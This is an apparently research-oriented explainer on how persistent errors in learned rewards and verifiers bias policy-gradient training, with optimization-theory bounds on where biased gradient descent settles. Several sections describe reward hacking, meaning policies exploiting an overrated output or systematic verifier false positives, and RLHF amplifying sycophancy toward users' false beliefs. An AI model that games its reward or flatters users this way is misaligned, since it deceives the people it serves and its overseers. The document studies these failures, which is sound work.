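# Where training ends when the learned reward stays biased: what optimization theory predicts

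## Learned rewards and the errors that do not average out

Reward training is a late stage in making a language model. The model produces outputs, a second program scores them, and an optimization method adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used for chat assistants, the scoring program is usually a neural network fitted to people's judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often used for mathematics and code, it is a checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests. In both cases the score only approximates what the developers want. Some of its errors cancel over many samples, but others point the same way every time, and more training does not remove them. Optimization theory, the mathematics of step-by-step improvement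 methods, includes results on where training settles under such a persistent error and how far that point can be from the intended one.

Gradient descent is the standard way to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that training can change. It aims to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does. The gradient lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Each step moves every parameter against its slope, by a distance equal to the slope's size times a small number called the step size. With the loss (x − 3)², a start at x = 0 and a step size of 0.1, the slope is −6, so the first step takes x to 0.6. The next takes it to 1.08, and the steps get shorter as x nears 3. The slope is zero at x = 3, so that is a stationary point. Gradient ascent reverses the sign to raise a quantity, such as average reward, instead of lowering it. In practice, training runs estimate the gradient from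 a sample of data, so every step has some error.

### Policies, rewards and a three-output example

A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For a language model the outputs are whole responses to a prompt. A softmax policy works through trainable scores: an output y with score s(y) gets the probability

π(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ_z exp(s(z)),

so raising one score takes probability away from every other output. The reference policy is the policy as it stands before reward training.

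The true reward r is the score the designers intend, and usually nobody can observe it during training. The proxy reward r̂ is the learned or programmed score that training maximizes instead. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They also count checkers as proxies, because unit tests never cover everything and mathematics rewards typically ignore the intermediate steps. The reward error e is r̂ − r for a given output.

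Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is correct, B is incomplete but usable, and C is worthless but has features that the reward model overrates.

| Output | True reward r | Proxy reward r̂ | Reward error e | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

Under the reference policy, the average true reward is 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.714, and the average proxy reward is 0.726. An auditor who checked this reward model on ordinary outputs would find an average error of 0.012 and might reasonably approve it. The proxy also correctly orders about 95% of the pairs of different outputs that the reference policy generates.

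Regret is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the trained policy. The best policy here always answers A and earns 1.0, so the reference policy starts with a regret of 0.286. The policy with the highest possible proxy reward always answers C, and its regret is 1.0, the maximum. How close a training run gets to that regret depends on the penalty and the length of the run.

The spread of the error (the largest e minus the smallest) is 1.2 in the example. Spread matters more than absolute size because a constant error is harmless. Adding 5 to every proxy reward raises every e by 5 but leaves the differences between outputs' rewards unchanged.

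### Policy-gradient training and the KL penalty

Policy-gradient methods perform gradient ascent on the average proxy reward. A run samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. For a softmax policy with a separate score per output, the equations of Shang and colleagues reduce to a short rule: s(y) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r̂(y) − V̂),

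where V̂ is the policy's current average proxy reward. The bracket is the output's advantage. At the reference policy the rule gives +0.082 for A, −0.087 for B and +0.005 for C. Output C has the largest advantage of the three, yet its score barely moves, because the policy almost never produces it.

Many training set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

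KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Stanford's statistics lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that the KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and generally changes when they are swapped. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of log(1/0.30) ≈ 1.20 from the reference policy, and one that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual RLHF objective as the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence. For any positive β, the penalty for always answering C is therefore almost four times the penalty for always answering A.

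### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each a calibrated score, so most preference data consist of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a latent score and that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

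If raters in the example followed this model with the true rewards, they would pick A over B about 60% of the time and A over C about 73% of the time. Training fits r̂ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)). This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Because the loss depends only on these differences, the data determine the scores only up to an added constant.

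Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when some set of scores reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly, the best fit with unlimited data recovers those probabilities for the pairs that raters compare. The proxy in the example implies a 45% chance of A beating C instead of 73%, so an error has entered somewhere between the true reward and the fit.

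### Noise, bias and systematic error

Suppose raters score output C directly, and its true reward is 0. In one group, each rating is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The typical error of the group's average is 0.1 after 100 ratings and 0.01 after 10,000. A second group's ratings vary in the same way, but each rater also adds 0.2 every time. The typical error of this group's average is about 0.22 after 100 ratings and 0.20 after 10,000, and no number of ratings brings it below 0.2. The random variation is noise, which has mean zero, and the constant 0.2 is bias. The error in a gradient estimate also splits into noise and bias, and the bias remains however many samples are used.

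For checkers that return only 0 or 1, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, between random noise and systematic error. Random noise is error that does not depend on the query or the output once the true reward is given. It is usually modeled as a verifier that flips a fixed share of its verdicts. Systematic error is a function of the query and the output, as when a verifier accepts wrong answers that are numerically close, or accepts any output that contains a certain word. Under random noise, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that pass) and the false-negative rate (the share of correct outputs that fail) stay constant through training. Under systematic error, both rates can change, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error. The overrating of C is systematic in this sense.

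Random errors of this type do not quite have mean zero, and the details matter later. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the algebra. With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ that depend on nothing but the true reward r, the average verdict is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r.

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, wrong outputs earn 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.8. Averaging over more samples does not recover the true rewards of 0 and 1. But all wrong outputs earn the same 0.1, so a policy gains nothing by favoring one over another, and correct outputs stay ahead as long as the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, the verifier's Youden index J, is above zero. A systematic error, by contrast, can give a particular wrong output a higher average reward than all the correct ones. In the training runs of Egashira and colleagues,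 random noise mostly delayed learning, while training with some kinds of systematic false positives ended in collapse.

### Why some reward errors survive unlimited data

More labels reduce the noise in a learned reward but not its bias. One source of bias is a reward model that cannot represent the raters' preferences. As data accumulate, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges, but to the member of the model family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) is the standard reference for the conditions under which this holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training is a KL projection of this kind, from the raters' real choice probabilities onto the ones that some set of scores can produce, with the most frequently compared pairs counting most.

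Suppose raters have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, and they compare every pair equally often. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. By symmetry, the closest fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the model. They arise when different attributes decide different comparisons.

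A Bradley–Terry fit can also rank policies in the wrong order, which is worse than a tie. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by repeated trials, gives an example with three policies. The first scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the second scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the third averages 0.85 with little variation. The second beats each of the others in about 70% of direct comparisons, so the fit places it above the third despite its lower average. More data only increases statistical confidence in the wrong order.

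Pooling people with different preferences produces an error even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. In an invented numerical version, 80% of users are well off and lose 0.1 from reading about the grant, and 20% are poor and gain 2.0. The average gain is +0.32, yet the information loses 80% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39 below the alternative's. The fit matches the choice probabilities exactly, but the sign is still wrong because a comparison records which option a person prefers and not by how much.

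In general, the learned reward provably orders outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others, not by average utility. The two orders can differ even when a majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. They agree when the hidden variation has the same well-behaved distribution for every output. Without such an assumption, no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it gets.

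Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of utilities, and measured how much of the variation the visible text accounted for. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 on data labelled for helpfulness, 0.77 on data labelled for harmlessness, and 0.53 on the two combined, so mixing labelling criteria had a measurable effect. Whether Borda count is an error depends on whether the designers intended average utility. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poor students in the example but would help if the people with extreme preferences wanted something dangerous.

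Raters can also share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence when the answer is wrong. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that effects average out like extra label noise if they are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference. A persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation even if the raters are independent of one another. They suggest that stress from working conditions could cause such a shift, but there are no measurements for this hypothesis yet. Better-documented biases involve length, agreement with the user, and the position of the answer, all catalogued in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

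The bias toward agreeing with users has been analysed most carefully. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assume unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, which rules out noise and limited capacity as causes. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they compare responses that agree with responses that correct. If the Bradley–Terry form holds, the learned reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement is positive. Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against each of nine correcting responses but only 1% of the time against a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative. In their tests of public reward models, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, agreement had the higher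 average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. That figure describes the finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the bias toward agreement came from the raters and how much from the fitting.

Finally, most outputs never get a label. Even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), and reward models are especially uncertain far from their training data. The recovery guarantee of Pukdee and colleagues covers only pairs that occur in the comparisons. In the running example, five comparisons between pairs of draws from the reference policy would miss C about 90% of the time, and C's score of 1.2 would then be pure extrapolation by the network. Unlimited sampling would eventually reach C, but real responses run to hundreds of words, and there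 are more possible responses than anyone could collect.

### How often current verifiers err

Programmed checkers avoid the problems of pooled preferences but make other mistakes. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers, and only 35–58% on general-science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. Language-model verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers, with some exceptions. The last column below gives the index J from above, computed from the two rates.

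| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM reward model, calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

If all these errors were random, each verifier would still rank correct answers above wrong ones on average, and J would describe the damage fairly well. We cannot tell from the error rates alone whether the errors are random. The answer keys also contain mistakes. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong.

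Nearly all such figures come from fixed collections of outputs, but during training the policy that a verifier checks keeps changing. One verifier that worked without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Audits of fixed outputs may therefore understate how often a policy in training encounters false positives it can exploit, though Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

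## How close biased gradient descent gets to a solution

A persistent reward error biases the gradient that every training step follows. Optimization theory treats such steps in a general form that leaves the source of the error open. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove upper limits on the gradient and the loss that remain after long training. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent with sampled gradients.)

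Let f be the loss, f* its lowest possible value, x the parameters and γ the step size. For reward training, f can be minus the average true reward, and f(x) − f* is then the regret. Each step is

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ g_t, with g_t = ∇f(x_t) + b(x_t) + n_t,

where ∇f is the true gradient, b the gradient bias and n the noise. The results need three conditions:

- The loss is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
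- The noise averages to zero, and its mean squared length is at most M‖∇f + b‖² + σ².
- The squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇f‖² + ζ², with m at least 0 and below 1.

The number m measures relative bias, which shrinks with the gradient, and ζ measures absolute bias, which can stay the same size all the way to the solution. With m = 0.25 and ζ = 0.2, for instance, the bias can have length up to 0.54 where the true gradient has length 1, and up to 0.2 where the true gradient is zero.

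### From one step to an error floor

The proof follows the loss through a single step. By smoothness, the new loss is at most the straight-line prediction plus L/2 times the squared length of the step. Averaging over the noise (written E) gives

E f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − γ⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ + (γ²L/2)(‖∇f + b‖² + E‖n‖²).

The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ is positive when u and v point in broadly the same direction. Noise averages to zero in the inner product, but not in the squared length, where positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

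By the noise condition, the last bracket is at most (M + 1)‖∇f + b‖² + σ². If the step size is at most 1/((M + 1)L), the whole right-hand side is then at most

f(x_t) + (γ/2)(‖∇f + b‖² − 2⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩) + γ²Lσ²/2.

Multiplying out the bracket leaves only ‖b‖² − ‖∇f‖². So, noise aside, the inequality guarantees progress only while the true gradient is longer than the bias. Putting in the limit on the bias gives the modified descent inequality:

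E f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (γ(1 − m)/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + γζ²/2 + γ²Lσ²/2.

To get from one step to a whole run, move the gradient term to the left and add up T steps. The intermediate losses cancel in pairs, and the average squared gradient over the run is at most

2(f(x_0) − f*)/(Tγ(1 − m)) + γLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m).

A limit on the gradient becomes a limit on the loss under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*) for some μ above zero. The condition rules out flat places where the loss is still high. (Whether policies satisfy it is a question for the section on training without a penalty.) Writing F_t for the expected gap to f* after t steps, the descent inequality becomes

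F_{t+1} ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m)) F_t + γζ²/2 + γ²Lσ²/2.

Each step shrinks the old gap by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount. Repeating this T times and summing the geometric series gives

F_T ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − m))^T F_0 + γLσ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

The terms that depend only on the bias set the error floors, which are ζ²/(1 − m) for the average squared gradient and ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) for the loss.

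Without the PL condition, the loss may not settle at any floor. Ajalloeian and Stich take a loss that equals |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 and is a smooth bowl inside it, and give the gradient a constant bias of −2. To the right of 1, the true slope is 1, so the estimate is −1 and every step moves x further right. The loss grows without limit, although the squared gradient never exceeds 1, well under its floor of 4.

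### What a smaller step size removes

The loss bound has one term each for the starting point, the noise and the bias. Longer training removes the starting term. A smaller step size γ reduces the noise term but requires more steps. Neither changes the bias term. In the descent inequality, the progress made in one step and the damage from bias are both proportional to γ, so the point where they balance does not depend on γ. The damage from noise is proportional to γ², so it becomes negligible next to the progress when γ is small.

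All of this is easy to check on the quadratic f(x) = μx²/2, which has its minimum at x = 0. Its gradient is μx. With a constant bias b and no noise, the update is x_{t+1} = x_t − γ(μx_t + b), which can be rewritten as

x_t + b/μ = (1 − γμ)^t (x_0 + b/μ).

The right-hand side goes to zero for any step size below 2/μ, so x converges to −b/μ. The loss there is b²/(2μ), which equals the floor with m = 0 and ζ = |b|.

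| Curvature μ | Bias b | End point | True gradient at the end | Drift in x | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Both rows have the same bias and the same remaining gradient. But where the loss is ten times flatter, x must be ten times as far from the minimum before the true slope is large enough to cancel the bias, and the loss ends ten times higher. Estimating how much the bias raises the loss therefore requires knowing the curvature as well as the size of the bias.

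If noise of variance σ² = 1 is added to the case μ = 1, b = 0.2, the long-run average loss at step size γ is exactly b²/(2μ) + γσ²/(2(2 − γμ)).

| Step size | Loss from noise | Loss from bias | Total | Theorem's limit | Steps to halve the distance to the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.02 | 0.0463 | 0.0700 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.0203 | 0.0205 | 693 |

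At the largest step size, more than half of the loss comes from noise, and cutting the step size to 0.01 would halve the total loss. The next cut takes ten times as many steps and barely reduces the loss further.

Ajalloeian and Stich ran a similar test on a badly conditioned ten-dimensional quadratic, with a step size of 0.01 and constant biases of 0.001 and 0.1. The small bias affected the final loss only in runs without noise, because in noisy runs the noise term was much larger. So a noisy run that levels off at the same loss as an unbiased one may still be biased. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Perturbed Forward-Backward Passes* (2026) reports a comparable experiment with errors in the gradient computation itself. As the step size went to zero, the gradient norm of the unperturbed run also went to zero. When every step had an error with non-zero mean, the gradient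 norm leveled off at a plateau that was higher for larger errors.

Decreasing the step size over time, as most training schedules do, does not help either. In *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods*, Jiang and Xiao (2026) work through the quadratic with μ = 1 and step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They start at the true minimum, where the loss is zero, with a bias of 0.2. Training raises the loss by moving x to −0.18 after nine steps and −0.198 after ninety-nine.

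A run that starts elsewhere can pass close to the solution. From x = 1 with a constant step size of 0.1 and no noise, x is almost exactly 0 after 17 steps, then continues to −0.2. The floor describes where training ends rather than the best point it visits, which is one reason stopping early can help. But the biased gradient doesn't show when to stop. The estimate is still 0.2 at x = 0, so training seems unfinished there, and it reaches zero only at x = −0.2, where training seems to have converged.

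Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable but Wrong* that, for learning in general, stable training shows that a model has adapted to its training signal, which may differ from the intended one. In one demonstration, they selected chest X-rays so that the diagnosis always coincided with the way the image was taken. The training loss fell normally and validation accuracy reached 97.9% on images with the same pairing, but accuracy dropped to about 40% on images that broke it. Every label was correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

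### Relative bias only slows training down

If ζ = 0, the bias term disappears from both bounds, and gradient descent can reach an exact solution however close m is to 1. The geometry is simple. A bias of length at most √m‖∇f‖ is shorter than the true gradient, so

⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ ≥ (1 − √m)‖∇f‖²,

which is positive wherever the true gradient is not zero. On average, the biased step still goes downhill. If m = 1 the guarantee fails, because the bias could then cancel the gradient everywhere and training would never move.

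With absolute bias, the estimated gradient eventually points in the wrong direction. In the quadratic with μ = 1 and b = 0.2, the true and estimated slopes have the same sign when x is above 0 or below −0.2. Between those points the true slope is negative and the estimate is positive, so every noiseless step goes uphill.

Top-k compression is the best-known source of relative bias. When many machines train one model together, sending whole gradients between them is slow, so each machine sends only the k largest of the d entries and sets the rest to zero. The discarded entries account for at most a fraction 1 − k/d of the gradient's squared norm, so m = 1 − k/d and ζ = 0. Keeping 1% of the entries gives m = 0.99, which cuts the guaranteed progress per step to a hundredth of its uncompressed value. If noise is the main limit on progress, the general bound on the number of steps for smooth losses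 grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m)², or 10,000. These are worst-case figures. When Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier with 1% of the entries, top-k compression reached the same training error as uncompressed training, but more slowly.

Much of the literature's optimism about biased gradients comes from this case. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) collects eight sets of assumptions from earlier papers and works out which imply which. Six of the eight leave no bias floor, and several of these were written for gradient compression. The other two, Ajalloeian and Stich's set and one that bounds the total error by a constant, allow a bias that persists where the true gradient is zero.

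Demidovich and colleagues also propose a weaker assumption that covers all eight. Instead of limiting the length of the bias, it asks that the average estimate point downhill, up to a constant:

⟨∇f, E g⟩ ≥ q‖∇f‖² − c.

A companion condition limits the mean squared length of g. The change matters for estimates that are too long but point the right way. An estimate of three times the true gradient has a bias twice as long as the gradient, so it violates the condition m < 1, but it is harmless if the step size is small enough. In the new terms it has q = 3 and c = 0. The remaining squared gradient is now at most c/q, and under the PL condition the remaining loss is at most c/(μq). The earlier model corresponds to q = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2, which gives the same floor for the gradient and twice the earlier floor for the loss. A positive c still leaves a floor that no step size removes.

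### Whether a better proof or a better method could lower the floor

The floors are upper limits, so a sharper proof might in principle bring them down. Ajalloeian and Stich exclude this with a construction. Take a fixed vector v of length ζ and let the bias at x be ρ(x)v, where

ρ(x)² = 1 + (m/ζ²)‖∇f(x)‖².

The squared length of this bias is ζ² + m‖∇f‖², the most that the condition allows. A noiseless run can come to rest only where the estimate is zero, which means ∇f = −ρv. There, ‖∇f‖² = ζ² + m‖∇f‖², so ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m).

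On the quadratic with μ = 1, ζ = 0.2 and m = 0.75, the factor ρ equals 2 at the resting point, so training ends at −0.4 with a loss of 0.08. With m = 0, it would end at −0.2 with a loss of 0.02. Relative bias is harmless alone, but it multiplies the loss caused by absolute bias, here by four.

The floor is tight in the sense that no lower one holds for every bias of the permitted size, but with a particular bias, training can end much closer to the solution. If the bias vanishes at the solution, for instance, training can end exactly there. Gaussian smoothing, which estimates a gradient from the change in loss between the current point and a random point nearby, is an intermediate case. For this method, the general theorem gives a neighborhood about d times larger than the one Nesterov and Spokoiny derived in 2017, where d is the number of parameters. Their proof uses the fact that the biased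 estimate is, on average, the exact gradient of a slightly smoothed loss. Policy training on a fixed proxy has a similar structure, since it follows the gradient of the average proxy reward. The general floor may therefore be higher than necessary for it, though a proxy with a large error isn't close to the true reward in the way that a smoothed loss is close to the original.

Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, ask how many gradient estimates any method needs to get down to the neighborhood of the floor. Suppose the bias is never longer than B, the starting loss is at most Δ above the minimum, and the target is a gradient of length about √(ε + B²). Up to a constant factor, the number of estimates must be at least

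ΔL/(ε + B²) + ΔLσ²/(ε² + B⁴).

This matches the number that Ajalloeian and Stich proved sufficient for plain SGD. The bound covers all "zero-respecting" methods, which change a parameter only after some gradient estimate has had a non-zero entry for it. The proof uses a loss whose coordinates form a chain, so that each estimate reveals at most one new coordinate, and usually none. Any such method therefore has to work through the coordinates one at a time, however it uses earlier estimates.

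With B above zero, the count stays finite even as ε goes to zero. For ΔL = σ = 1, it is about 650 at B = 0.2 and 10,100 at B = 0.1, again up to a constant. A smaller bias allows a more accurate result, but reaching it takes more training. The theory does not guarantee any improvement from steps beyond that count. The lower bound applies to the number of estimates. The height of the floor follows from the construction above.

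Curvature information does not remove the bias either. Shyam and Bullins also analyze methods that use second and higher derivatives, which may be biased too. Better derivative information can speed up the approach. For a bias of fixed size, one of their algorithms needs on the order of 1/ε² estimates, while a simpler one needs 1/ε³. But the target is still a gradient of order ε + B, so the remaining gradient is proportional to the bias.

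### Adaptive optimizers

Language-model training rarely uses plain SGD. Adaptive methods such as Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam rescale each step using the sizes of past gradients. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove that for smooth losses, Adagrad and RMSProp bring the expected squared gradient down to the order of log n/√n + b_n after n steps, where b_n depends on the bias. The first term goes to zero as n grows, but b_n does so only if the bias does.

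In one experiment, Adagrad ran on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with a bias of size n^(−α) at step n. A constant bias (α = 0) left a gap that never closed. With α = 1/4, the run converged as fast as one without bias, and faster decay brought no visible gain. This fits the theory, because at α = 1/4 the squared bias shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as the error from the optimizer itself.

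In the quadratic example, rescaling alone cannot help, because multiplying the estimate μx + b by any positive factor leaves its only stationary point at −b/μ. Jiang and Xiao reach a matching result for a wide class of methods that includes Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer for matrix parameters. Under their assumptions, the iterates end within ε̄/μ of the target, where ε̄ bounds the long-run bias of the rescaled update and μ measures how strongly the ideal update points toward the target. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (2026) also finds a neighborhood whose radius depends on the bias, provided that the iterates stay bounded.

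### Biases that can be driven to zero

Some papers on biased gradients do reach exact convergence, because they study errors that the user can reduce. In Song, Weissmann and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR*, bias is a design parameter. LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is a standard control problem in which a policy steers a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. The system's matrices are unknown, so one of their methods estimates them from data and computes the policy gradient from the estimates. The gradient is biased at every step, but the bias shrinks as data accumulate. If its expected size falls like t^(−β) and the step size like t^(−κ), with κ between 1/2 and 1 and κ + β above 1, then with a probability that the user can set in advance, the policy converges to the optimum. (The step sizes must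 also be small enough to keep the run in the region where the assumptions hold.)

Other methods also let the user reduce the bias. Surendran and colleagues consider Monte Carlo estimates whose bias is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so using more samples at later steps reduces it. With Gaussian smoothing, the user can shrink the smoothing radius. Variance-reduction methods also use biased estimates, but their bias vanishes on its own as the parameters approach the solution.

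Gradient descent can also reach the exact solution when the error never shrinks, if the error has a known structure. *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies analog chips that respond differently to upward and downward changes of a parameter. Suppose a chip carries out upward changes in full but only 80% of each downward change. At the true minimum, noisy gradient steps of +1 and −1 that occur equally often should cancel, but on this chip they raise the parameter by 0.1 per step on average. This bias grows with the noise. Wu and colleagues show that SGD on such hardware in effect minimizes the loss plus a penalty whose strength is proportional to the noise. They add an auxiliary variable, set up so that the penalty pulls it toward the value it should have anyway, and the method then converges to the exact solution of the original problem.

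Training on a fixed reward model offers no such control, because sampling more responses per step doesn't reduce the bias. Developers can collect new labels and refit the reward model during training, but to reduce biases that would remain even with unlimited data, they would also have to change the model or the questions they ask raters.

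## Where the iterates settle

Error floors limit how large the gradient and the loss can remain after long training. They do not give the position of the parameters, and in a policy that position decides which outputs become likely. Results on the late iterates (the parameter values that training visits after many steps) make up to three separate claims:

- The gradient is small.
- The loss is near a critical value, meaning the loss at some stationary point.
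- The parameters are near a stationary point.

The gradient can be small far from any stationary point. The loss log(1 + x²) has its only stationary point at 0, yet at x = 1,000 its slope is 0.002 and its value is 13.8. The loss can also be near a critical value when no stationary point is nearby. For example, x⁴/4 − x²/2 has stationary points at −1, 0 and 1, with critical values −1/4, 0 and −1/4. At x = √2 it equals the critical value 0, but its slope is 1.41 and the nearest stationary point is 0.41 away.

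### The limiting flow and its chain-recurrent points

As the step size shrinks, the path of noiseless gradient descent approaches a solution of the differential equation

dx/dt = −∇f(x),

which describes a point sliding continuously downhill. Mathematicians call the set of all such paths the flow. Noise averages out over many small steps, so a noisy run also follows the flow more and more closely. A persistent bias keeps pushing it off.

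The points where a slightly disturbed path can stay forever are called chain-recurrent. To define them, consider a trip that starts within one jump of a point, follows the flow for at least a set minimum time, jumps by at most a set maximum length, follows the flow again, and so on. The point is chain-recurrent if some such trip returns to within one jump of it, however long the minimum time and however short the maximum jump. On the bowl x²/2, the point x = 1 is not chain-recurrent. With a minimum time of 1 and jumps of at most 0.1, a trip that starts at 1.1 slides to about 0.40 or lower, jumps back to about 0.50 at most, and then slides further down, so it never returns to within 0.1 of x = 1.

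Every stationary point is chain-recurrent if the loss has a Lipschitz gradient (is L-smooth for some L). The converse can fail, but only if the critical values form a set of positive length, so that small jumps between stationary points can undo the decrease in loss along the gradient flow. This cannot happen if the loss has at least as many continuous derivatives as parameters.

With a bias, the iterates need not converge to a single point. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from the origin in the plane, and the bias pushes the parameters outward with strength 0.1 and sideways with strength 0.1. The outward push balances the gradient at a distance of 0.1, and the sideways push moves the iterates around a circle of that radius forever. Every point on the circle is then a limit point, meaning that the iterates come arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. A fixed proxy reward cannot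 cause this circling, because the biased gradient is then the gradient of a function, the average proxy reward.

### Tadić and Doucet's bounds

*Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search* (Tadić and Doucet, 2017) bounds the distance from the late iterates to these sets. Let ζ now be the long-run size of the gradient bias (the upper limit of its length), d the number of parameters, and C a constant that can differ from one entry to the next. The result requires that the step sizes go to zero while their sum goes to infinity, and that the noise averages out. Its strength depends on how smooth the loss is.

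| Loss | Late gradient | Late loss | Late parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally Lipschitz gradient | no rate | no rate | within ψ(ζ) of the chain-recurrent set |
| p times differentiable, p > d | at most Cζ^(q/2) | swings by at most Cζ^q | within ψ(ζ) of a stationary point |
| Real-analytic | at most Cζ^(1/2) | within Cζ of a critical value | within Cζ^ρ of a stationary point |

Here q = (p − d)/(p − 1), the exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, and ψ is a function that goes to zero as ζ does. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks built only from analytic parts, such as softmax and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic.

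The middle row is weak for large models. With 10 parameters, 11 derivatives and a bias ζ of 0.001, q is 0.1 and ζ^(q/2) is 0.71. With 100 derivatives, ζ^(q/2) falls to 0.043, close to the 0.032 of the analytic case. A model with a billion parameters needs more than a billion derivatives for the row to apply.

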